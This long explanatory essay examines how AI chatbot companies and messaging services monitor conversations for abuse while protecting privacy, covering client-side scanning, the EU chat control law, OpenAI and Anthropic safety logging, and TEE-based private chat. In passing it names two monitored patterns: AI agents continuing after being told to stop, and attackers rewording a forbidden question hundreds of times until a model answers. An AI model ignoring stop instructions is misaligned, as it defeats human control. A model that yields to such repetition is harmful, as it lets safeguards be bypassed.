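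A harder problem was that governments might force Apple to add other pictures to the list, for example to find people who share photographs of a protest. Two American digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, feared this would happen, according to Educated Guesswork, the blog of the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Apple replied that no single government could add an entry, that it would refuse such requests, and that its reviewers would reject anything other than child abuse. It also ships the same operating system worldwide, so it could not give a dissident a special list. Users would be able to check that they had the standard list by comparing a code on their phone with one that Apple published.

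These are good safeguards against a secret change by one country. But a matching code proves only that everyone has the same list. An outside auditor could confirm that every entry came from two organisations, but not what the pictures showed. Two allied governments could agree to add the same picture. Apple has promised to refuse, but it might not be able to keep that promise if it received a valid court order.

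*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes the general case against client-side scanning. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography. They argue that scanning on a server examines what a user has handed to a company, while a scanner on a phone could also search notes the user never meant to send. Antivirus software also runs on the device, but it works for the user. Because client-side scanning searches everybody without suspicion, the authors call it bulk interception and want the law to treat it like wiretapping.

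They also think it would make phones less secure, because it would give hackers, corrupt employees and abusive partners a new system to exploit. As an example of how insiders can defeat a secure design, they cite Encrochat, an encrypted chat service popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over its update server and sent users a doctored version of the app.

They predict above all that the scanning would expand, since "only policy decisions" would confine it to abuse images. Apple can already change the software on every iPhone, so a determined government could order it to build a scanner from nothing. But a company can resist that order more easily than an order to expand an existing scanner. In 2016, when an American court told Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple objected that it would have to write new software. It could not have made that objection about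 a scanner it had already installed.

### What Apple dropped and what it kept

Apple at first denied that the system created a backdoor (Gurman, *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor*, Bloomberg, 2021). It postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022. That same month, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. If users turn it on, Apple can't scan their photo libraries on its servers either.

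Apple gave its reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, in August 2023. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves. He added that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages. Apple had rejected much of this argument two years earlier.

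Apple kept a feature called Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures in its Messages app. Software on the phone blurs such a picture, offers help, and requires the child to confirm before viewing or sending it. The software does not compare pictures with a list of abuse images or report anything to Apple or the police. If it flags a picture by mistake, the child has to tap one more time to continue.

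Apple originally planned to notify the parents of children under 13 who went ahead after two warnings. Critics feared that this would expose gay children to hostile parents, and Apple removed the notices before release. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a reader who points out that the feature is meant to protect children from nudity, while the EU's plan is meant to catch adults who share abuse images. Communication Safety can be useful even if it misses many pictures, but it doesn't help a child whose abuser willingly exchanges them.

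### The EU's move away from compulsory scanning

In the EU, companies need a legal exception even to scan messages voluntarily. Since December 2020 the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered messaging apps and webmail. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception so that companies could keep scanning for child abuse, and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

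The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a permanent law on 11 May 2022. The proposal would let authorities issue detection orders compelling a service to search for abuse material and grooming (an adult's approaches to a child in preparation for sexual abuse). The draft included end-to-end encrypted services, which would have had to use client-side scanning, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Opponents called the proposal "chat control".

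In November 2023, the European Parliament decided it would accept detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. It also wanted encrypted messages excluded. The Council, which represents the national governments, took two more years to agree on its own position. Denmark, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2025, tried to revive compulsory detection, including on encrypted services, but gave up that autumn after Germany and other countries resisted (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*).

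On 26 November 2025 the Council settled on a text without detection orders. Companies would have to assess the risk of abuse on their services, and the temporary permission to scan voluntarily would become permanent. High-risk services might have to help develop technology against abuse. Euronews (2025) reported that large technology companies broadly welcomed the compromise. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law, called it a "Trojan Horse" because it would make mass scanning permanent.

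The Council wants to let companies scan all their users' messages if they choose. The Parliament would rather compel companies to scan the messages of particular suspects, as Meister (2026) explains in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. The Council's voluntary system can therefore affect far more people than the Parliament's compulsory one.

### The temporary rules lapse and return

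Negotiations over the permanent law began in December 2025, and the temporary exception was due to expire the following April. The Commission proposed extending it to April 2028. The Parliament wanted a shorter extension that would let companies look for new images or grooming only in targeted cases after a specific report. Talks failed on 16 March 2026, and ten days later the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, was gravely concerned about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

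The exception lapsed on 3 April, and a new one did not get through the Parliament until July. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Rejection at that stage required a majority of all 720 members, so the text stood. The Parliament added an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which the Council accepted later that month. The new rules run to 3 April 2028.

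The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows companies to scan pictures, videos and text for child abuse on several conditions:

- They may not scan messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" rule out checking a message on the phone just before encrypting it.
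- A person must confirm a suspected new abuse image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it. A match with a known image doesn't require this.
- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content".
- Companies must tell users clearly about the scanning, handle complaints, and delete the data within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse.
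- They must publish how many cases they find and how often each technology is wrong.

The first of these reports should appear in early 2027. If they include monthly figures, researchers could see how many cases depended on scanning by comparing the months before, during and after the lapse, which would be a cleaner comparison than either side has had before.

### The dispute in December 2026

By late November 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about the rules for scanning everything else. A cable from Germany's mission in Brussels, dated 18 November, listed at least nine governments that wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Some others wanted to exclude grooming,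 and some wanted to allow scanning only for known images. The Parliament insisted that scanning be limited to known images and specific suspects, and that a judge approve it beforehand.

Then a document leaked on 1 December reopened the question of encryption. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would remove a legal obstacle for companies that wanted to scan, or that a government pressed to volunteer, but it would not compel Signal or WhatsApp to scan anything.

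Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, took the other side and told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay". National ambassadors discussed the proposals on 2 December, and the next round of negotiations was due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

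Some of the evidence offered for scanning doesn't support searching private messages. In the German cable, Spain's representative argued for scanning on the grounds that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find those videos, TikTok could have removed them without searching anyone's private messages. The Internet Watch Foundation makes a better argument, that matching known images works and reveals little about other pictures. But whether a company should search millions of people whom nobody suspects doesn't depend on accuracy alone. According to a representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, the Commission's own assessment didn't clearly establish whether voluntary scanning was proportionate.

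### Recognising a picture and judging a conversation

The governments that would stop at known images are drawing a sensible technical line. The table compares four tasks that politicians often discuss together.

| Task | What the software has to decide | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | Whether a picture is the same as a listed one | The source of each entry, and how often other pictures match |
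| New abuse image | Whether a picture shows child abuse | Error rates on test pictures |
| Grooming | Whether an adult is preparing to abuse a child | Error rates on conversations that experts have labelled, sometimes differently |
| Crisis detection | Whether a person is in danger | The same, though often nobody learns whether the danger was real |

People make the difficult judgement about whether an image shows abuse before they add it to the list of known images. The software doesn't have to interpret the picture, so Apple could measure its errors by testing it on 100 million ordinary photographs. There is no such list for grooming. "Don't tell your mum" may come from an abuser or from an uncle planning a birthday party, and telling them apart requires the rest of the conversation. Talk of suicide also has to be interpreted in context.

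In 2021 Europol searched messages for some 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues write that such a list, if used on everybody's phone, would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. Language models now do much better because they can take context into account. But a model tells an uncle from an abuser by working out what the conversation is about, which the EU's temporary rules forbid. Read strictly, the rules therefore permit crude text scanning but prohibit the kind most likely to be accurate.

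A threshold also works less well for text. Apple could get from one error in a million to one in a trillion because its system would rarely misidentify many unrelated photographs together, but errors about text tend to repeat. If a classifier mistakes the first chapter of a crime novel for a real plan, it will probably make the same mistake in the next 29, so waiting for 30 flags would do little to protect the novelist. Waiting would also be far too slow for somebody in a suicidal crisis.

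### Child abuse reports from OpenAI

American law requires companies to report child abuse images but not to search for them. The reason is constitutional. If the government compelled the search, a court could treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence because nobody had obtained a warrant. A law that made chatbot companies monitor for violent threats might face the same problem. A very large company that knowingly fails to report child abuse faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Since 2024 the duty to report has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex, which often appear only in text.

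OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content between January and June 2026. That was 69% more reports than in the same months of 2025, when it sent 75,027 covering 74,559 pieces. OpenAI now files about 700 reports a day. At that rate, it sends NCMEC roughly 300 reports for each referral it made to the police in the third quarter.

OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or the same picture, and that it sends supplementary reports in the worst cases, so these figures don't show the number of offenders or children. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or more duplicates. OpenAI doesn't publish how many reports were mistaken or how many led to the rescue of a child. Abelson and colleagues complained about the same lack of data in 2021, when Facebook had reported more than 20 million suspected cases in a year and nobody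 had published proper statistics on what became of them.

Matching can find a known abuse image that someone uploads to ChatGPT, but not one that someone asks ChatGPT to create, because a new image isn't on any list of known images. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends that companies also look for suspicious requests and for repeated attempts to get around a refusal. It recommends that American states make clear that such attempts are crimes even when the software produces nothing.

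This requires OpenAI to judge what users mean as well as recognise pictures. A survivor describing past abuse may use some of the same words as an offender, and so may a man who is attracted to children and wants help never to act on it. The Dunkelfeld project in Berlin treats such men in confidence. OpenAI recommends human review before any report, and says that reports about enticement should include enough of the chat to make its meaning clear. Both would help, and including the context would avoid disputes like the one over missing replies in the Brazilian farmer's case.

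### When the company is part of the conversation

Some of the objections to client-side scanning are much weaker for a chatbot. When two friends use an encrypted app, a scanner gives a third party access to a conversation that doesn't need one. ChatGPT can't answer a message without processing it on OpenAI's computers, so a safety check there doesn't bypass end-to-end encryption or add software to the user's phone. OpenAI can also keep its classifiers secret, which makes them harder to evade or to trick with forged material. It has a stronger reason to check than a messaging company does, because its own product might write the grooming message or generate the abuse image.

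EU law already treats private messages and chatbot conversations differently. The confidentiality rules behind the chat control dispute apply to services that carry messages between people, and a chatbot is probably not one of them. OpenAI would then not need a special exception to scan ChatGPT conversations, or have to meet the exception's conditions, such as publishing error rates. General data protection law still applies. The confidentiality rules limit what a company may look for when you tell a friend about an affair on an unencrypted messaging app, but probably not when you tell ChatGPT.

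That gap is hard to justify for intimate use. When Abelson and colleagues discuss borderline systems such as online backups, they consider whether people are meant to use them as a private space, as well as where the computer is located. They were not writing about chatbots, but there is a good case for treating a companion chatbot as such a space if its maker advertises it as a confidant. Their worry about people censoring themselves applies fully to such a chatbot.

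Their worry about expansion applies even more to classifiers built on language models. To make Apple's system look for protest photographs, a government would have had to get fingerprints of particular pictures past two organisations and Apple's reviewers. A company that uses a language model as its classifier may only need to add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "also flag users who plan to attend a protest". Users would see no difference, and no published code would change.

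Chatbot companies could adopt some of Apple's precautions against this. They could publish the categories their software looks for, apply the same categories to every user in a country, and let an outside auditor inspect the software's instructions and each change to them. The auditor could not verify every judgement the software makes, because there is no list to check it against, but could at least confirm that the instructions for detecting child abuse and suicide risk did not also cover protesters.

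## Automated checks that report a warning but not the text

A company can limit monitoring by publishing what its software looks for, and by restricting what employees receive when the software finds something. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets software search business customers' conversations for signs of misuse and gives OpenAI's staff a short warning but not the conversation's text. Anthropic announced a similar system soon afterwards. Its earlier system, Clio, reports only on large groups of conversations.

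### Zero data retention

Many companies build products on OpenAI's models and send users' messages to them through its API, a connection between their software and OpenAI's. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can instead get zero data retention, which means OpenAI stores neither the messages nor the answers. Its software still checks every exchange as it happens, but can't compare one exchange with another.

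Some dangers are hard to see in a single message. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks which security tools can detect remote access. Each question could come from a student, but together they may point to a cyberattack. Suicide risk can also build up across conversations, as it allegedly did with Adam Raine. Software that scored his last photograph on its own rated it harmless.

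### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an American consultancy, describes the technical steps from OpenAI's guide for customers, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains what happens to the warnings. For a customer with zero data retention, the process is roughly this:

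1. A classifier checks each exchange. If it refers the exchange for a closer look, or if a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
2. The system writes the encrypted record to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The customer must leave it there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy.
3. Automated systems examine related records together and look for patterns.
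4. If they find a likely risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can look up the text.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the customer's account.

If the customer also turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the records. But OpenAI's software still has to read the text at some point to judge it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that, for both companies, a promise that employees can't see something is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. A promise about employees protects a user who worries about a stranger reading her messages, but it does much less for one who worries about a government ordering OpenAI to search for something new.

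The name "zero retention" also becomes confusing, because a business customer that used to discard its users' chats must now keep some of them for a month, including chats that the sampling rule selected without any sign of danger. The records are encrypted, but the customer has to protect them, and a court might order it to hand them over.

OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models after notifying those customers in writing. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted logs itself and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. The announcement promises that customers will control the encryption keys and that staff will have no copy, so any legally required review would presumably need the customer's help. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for cases where it is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity",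 staff may read text that the classifiers flag. This power is sensible when a customer may be planning an attack, but it means that OpenAI can end the promise of no human readers by giving notice.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its exact criteria for unsafe activity or an independent audit when the two systems were announced. By contrast, Meta (2026) runs WhatsApp's scam alert entirely on the user's phone and publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outside researchers can confirm that it detects only scams. Meta also lists every version publicly before using it, and has designed the system so that the company can't send a special version to one person. However, publishing the weights lets scammers test messages at home until one gets through. That matters less for suicide risk, because few people in a crisis are trying to evade a classifier.

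### Contesting a warning that nobody at OpenAI can check

In ordinary monitoring, a reviewer who reads a flagged crime novel can dismiss the flag. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's employees see only a warning such as "violence, high severity". The customer can read the flagged text in its own storage and, if it thinks the software made a mistake, can show OpenAI the relevant part.

This is fairer than having no appeal, and the customer decides how much to reveal. But customers can prove their innocence only by giving up the privacy the system was supposed to protect. A hospital may be unable to share a patient's words even when they would clear up the matter at once. A customer who really was planning an attack could also quote selectively, sending an innocent passage from the same day. OpenAI could guard against this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each record in its index and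 checking that the text it receives matches.

The person who typed the words may not be involved in handling the warning. If a novelist writes with an app built on OpenAI's models, the app's maker gets the alert and decides whether to appeal. The maker may find it easier to close her account than to appeal.

OpenAI also loses a good way to find its mistakes. Facebook improved its suicide classifier by training it on posts that reviewers had dismissed. If OpenAI's staff can't read flagged text, they learn about false alarms mainly from customers who complain, and don't hear about the ones customers ignore. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building such systems, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems in the summary of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

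Suspected child abuse images are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for a person to review even under zero data retention. Without that review, a software error could lead to a report that ruins somebody's life.

However, review doesn't always correct a mistake. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who photographed his toddler's infected groin at a nurse's request. Google flagged the images and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A parent using a health app built on OpenAI's models could send the same kind of picture, and a stranger would then look at it.

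### Anthropic's 30-day rule and what replaced it

Anthropic first dealt with the same problem by ending zero retention for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, businesses that use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 have had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic then deletes them automatically unless its software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, and approved reviewers can read it through a process that logs their access.

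Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only over many requests. In one technique, an attacker rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until the model answers. Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

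Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Records are still kept for 30 days, but they can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. When the software flags something, the warning goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5 with no retention, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential.

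| System | Who stores the text | Who gets the warning | Can the AI company's staff read flagged text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic has approved them |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI sees the category and severity | Only if the customer shares it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | No |

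Sending warnings to the customer works well when the customer is a bank and the culprit is one of its employees, because the bank knows who that person is and whether the work was authorised. But a customer that is itself the problem, such as a fraudulent company, can ignore the warnings. OpenAI can at least use the category and severity to cut such a company off.

### A suicidal message passes through the system

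The patterns OpenAI names in its announcement are people probing its safeguards, coordinating across accounts or disguising threats as research, and AI agents continuing after someone tells them to stop. Self-harm is not among them, but suppose for this example that Private Safety Processing has a category for it, and that a small company runs a companion app on OpenAI's API with zero data retention.

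On Monday a user asks the app who usually takes in a dog when its owner dies. On Thursday she writes that she has finished the letters to her children and feels calm for the first time in months. The model has to read her message to answer it, so it can respond kindly and give her a crisis number without storing the text or involving an employee.

The classifier refers Thursday's message, and the system encrypts it and saves it to the app company's storage. Monday's question about a dog would make Thursday's message more alarming, but the system can compare the two only if it also stored the question. The classifier probably would not have referred the question, so whether it was stored depends on whether the sampling rule selected it.

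OpenAI then learns that something related to self-harm, of high severity, happened in this company's app. It doesn't learn the user's name, that she has children, or what the letters say, so its staff can't tell whether she is planning to die or writing a scene for a play. They have nobody to call, and the police couldn't act on just a category and a severity.

OpenAI can still act against the app company's account. That might help against a hacker, but here it would take away the companion of a woman who may have nobody else to talk to that night. The useful response has to come from the app company, which can open the message and may have her email address or phone number. A hospital might have a nurse on duty to read the message and contact her. A start-up with six employees may not look at the alert until morning, and anyone who reads it will be a stranger with no training in suicide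 prevention.

Withholding the text is a greater loss when the threat is to others. OpenAI's staff argued for reporting Jesse Van Rootselaar because they had read what she wrote. If they had seen only a category and a severity, they could not have judged whether the danger was credible, and whoever ran the app would have had to make the decision.

### ChatGPT's own users are not covered

When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, it was for eligible business and API customers. Axios reported that zero data retention does not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, whose data settings stayed the same. This doesn't appear to have changed by early December 2026, as OpenAI's developer documentation still describes the system only for the API. Anthropic's 30-day rule also left out consumers, because Anthropic already kept what they typed into the Free, Pro and Max versions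 of Claude.

The strongest protection therefore goes to organisations with legal teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the companies that helped shape OpenAI's system include Glean and Abridge. Glean makes software for searching a company's documents, and Abridge drafts medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. OpenAI's staff may therefore be unable to read what a patient tells her doctor, even though they can read the same words if she types them into ChatGPT. Even people who use a companion app built on the API are protected only from OpenAI, because the app's maker is the "customer" who holds the text and the keys.

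Businesses are a practical place to start because they have their own storage and security staff, and sign contracts that make them responsible for their users' behaviour. An individual would have to keep the text on a phone, which she might lose. If she alone received the warnings, nobody else would learn of a threat she had made against another person.

For suicide risk, though, a consumer version could be useful. A user who has signed up for Trusted Contact could choose to have the software send its warning straight to her friend, without a reviewer reading anything. Under the earlier illustrative figures for enrolled users, about one warning in six would be a false alarm. Some users would accept that to keep strangers from seeing the conversation, and it would be reasonable to let them choose.

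### Clio: reports on groups

Anthropic uses Clio to learn what people in general use Claude for (Tamkin et al., 2024). Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies a person. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description, such as "advice about a partner's infidelity". Clio drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details before an analyst sees them.

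To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, since one person may discuss a spreadsheet and a divorce in the same chat. The researchers also found that each step removed more private information, until almost none was left in the final descriptions. But Clio still depends on Claude to recognise what is private, including details that identify someone without a name.

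Anthropic has used Clio to improve its monitoring by finding groups of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged by mistake, including questions about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. In a 2025 study, Anthropic ran Clio on about 4.5 million conversations and estimated, without anyone having to read them, that 2.9% involved support, advice or companionship.

Staff can also use Clio to find individuals if its operator lets them trace a group back to the accounts in it. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines because their prompts were similar, and it shut them down. The privacy of a Clio report therefore depends on who can trace it back to accounts. Anthropic could give researchers a version that can't be traced and restrict the traceable version to abuse investigators.

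### Differential privacy and Urania

A minimum group size can fail to protect privacy against someone who already knows a lot. Suppose Clio shows a group only if it contains at least 50 accounts, and somebody suspects a colleague of asking Claude about leaving the priesthood. He opens 49 accounts and asks about it from each. If a group on that subject appears in the report, at least one other person must have asked. The attack is far-fetched because ordinary users can't see Clio's internal reports.

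Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It requires that a report look almost the same whatever any one person wrote. Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that differ only in one person's data. A method M satisfies the strictest form of the definition if, for every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so one person's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleague asked about leaving the priesthood. The report can raise that estimate to at most about 23%, however much else he knows. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker definition that allows a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

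The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. For a simple count with ε at 1, the noise typically changes the answer by about one. That barely affects a report that 10,000 people discussed suicide, but it hides whether any particular person was among them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a system that applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts the keywords in each group, and it discards words that appear in too few conversations. A language model then writes a description of each group from the remaining keywords alone. Because the model never receives the conversations, it can't reveal a detail from any one of them, and the mathematical privacy guarantee holds whatever the model writes.

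The researchers compared Urania with a pipeline modelled on Clio by trying to work out whether a particular conversation had been in the data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always being right, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the other pipeline. Neither leaked much in this test, but only Urania has a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. Urania gives less detail, though, because it drops rare subjects. For intimate use, those may be the ones a safety team most needs to hear about, such as a new kind of delusion that a chatbot encourages in a few dozen people.

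Differential privacy also prevents such a report from helping one person in a crisis. An alert is useful only if it is much more likely when she is suicidal than when she isn't, and the guarantee limits how much more likely it can be. With ε at 1, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of users who weren't in danger could catch at most 2.7% of those who were. If 0.15% of users were in danger, no more than about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Raising ε enough to make the alerts useful would also let the report reveal who was suicidal.

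Clio's reports can't help her either, because they leave out names and small groups. Anthropic might learn from them on Friday that many people wrote about farewell letters this week and that Claude often missed the meaning. It could then improve Claude's replies for the next person who writes about such letters.

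## Chatbots whose operators cannot read the conversations

Clio and Private Safety Processing limit what employees see, but the company's software still reads the text, and the company decides what that software does with it. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, designed his chatbot service Confer to give its operator no access to chats. He says that only users can read their Confer chats, according to Constantin's *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (2026).

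Rosano's *Confessions to a data lake* quotes Confer's reasoning that people use language models for unfiltered thinking they might otherwise do in a private journal, but that their words end up in a company's "data lake", a large store of text for analysis. Confer argues that an honest interface would show a group chat that included the company's employees and business partners.

### One message, from the phone to the model and back

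Suppose a woman tells Confer that her husband frightens her. In outline, her message goes through these steps:

1. Her device encrypts her conversations with a key that it generates and stores itself, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. She logs in with a passkey, a secret tied to her device, instead of a password.
2. The device asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware of exactly which code it is running. It compares this with the fingerprint of the code that Confer has published. If the two differ, it should send nothing.
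3. The device encrypts the message so that only the checked code can open it. Confer's other systems pass the message along without being able to read it.
4. The code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. There it decrypts the message, and the language model computes a reply.
5. The code encrypts the reply before it leaves the TEE, and the woman's device decrypts it. Confer stores the conversation too, but only in encrypted form, according to *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging* (2026).

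The encryption is useless unless the device knows who holds the other key. In a common version of the exchange, the device picks a secret number a and the TEE picks a secret number b. They send each other aG and bG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, as in Apple's scheme for photographs. Both can then compute the shared key abG, but an eavesdropper who sees only aG and bG can't. A dishonest employee could still intercept the exchange and send the device a key of his own. To prevent this, the hardware signs three things together:

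(fingerprint of the code, bG, r)

Here r is a random number that the device has just chosen. The signature ties the key to the checked code, and r shows that the attestation is not a copy of an old one.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a chat system of this type on Nvidia's H100 chip. They found that the protection added negligible delay for large enough models, such as one with 32 billion parameters.

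### What the user must still trust

The woman no longer has to rely on Marlinspike's promise not to look. If a court ordered Confer to produce her stored chats, it could hand over only encrypted text. But she still has to trust:

- her own device and the Confer software on it, which handle her words before encryption;
- the companies that make the chips, because their signatures are the only evidence that the TEE is genuine;
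- the published code, and whoever has checked that it does nothing else with her message;
- the people with physical access to the server;
- Confer with whatever it can learn without reading the text, such as when she connects.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes the benefit of a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Someone who wants to read the woman's message then has to defeat or corrupt both Confer and the chip maker's protection.

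Attackers with physical access are the hardest to defend against. In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including some used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a sealed one. The attack requires access to the hardware, which the data centre's operator has and a remote hacker doesn't. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, therefore argues that this kind of computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

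Meta uses the same approach on a much larger scale. In May, its *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that the security firm Trail of Bits examined before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them severe.

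In one problem, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the code's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to add a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, attestations contained no fresh random number like r. Anyone who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons for each.

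Smaller companies have had real break-ins. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, apparently dropped three of those providers. One was Phala, which runs only services based on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Its breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE.

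At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE between 6 and 8 November. The hardware worked, but NEAR AI had set no password on an administrative function of the software that served its models. Volunteers had noted the missing password in August but overlooked two other flaws that the attacker needed. According to Miller, the software that several of these services run on has had one professional audit, in 2025.

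An attestation therefore proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. Confer's code is open, so outsiders can look for flaws. Most people who confide in a chatbot cannot do this themselves, so they have to trust those outsiders to do it.

### Is this end-to-end encryption?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thinks trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't resolve the conflict between secure messaging and AI. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that end-to-end encryption helps give a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging app can't see the messages. With a TEE, the key and the readable text are both inside a machine in a data centre, and the guarantee also depends on hardware and code.

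Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, agree that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is different from end-to-end encryption, but call Meta's system the closest equivalent available for a service that has to compute on a server. Whether a TEE improves privacy depends on what it replaces. If you have WhatsApp's AI summarise a friend's message, the text goes to a server that would otherwise never have had it in readable form. A TEE is a clear improvement if you would otherwise tell ChatGPT about your marriage, because OpenAI would receive that text in readable form. Confer and Meta should still not call TEE processing end-to-end encryption without qualification, because users will take the term to mean what it means on Signal.

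### Models on the user's own device

Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. Programs such as LM Studio and GPT4All, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends, let people download a model and chat with it offline. No company holds these conversations, so they can't be stolen from its servers or obtained from it by court order.

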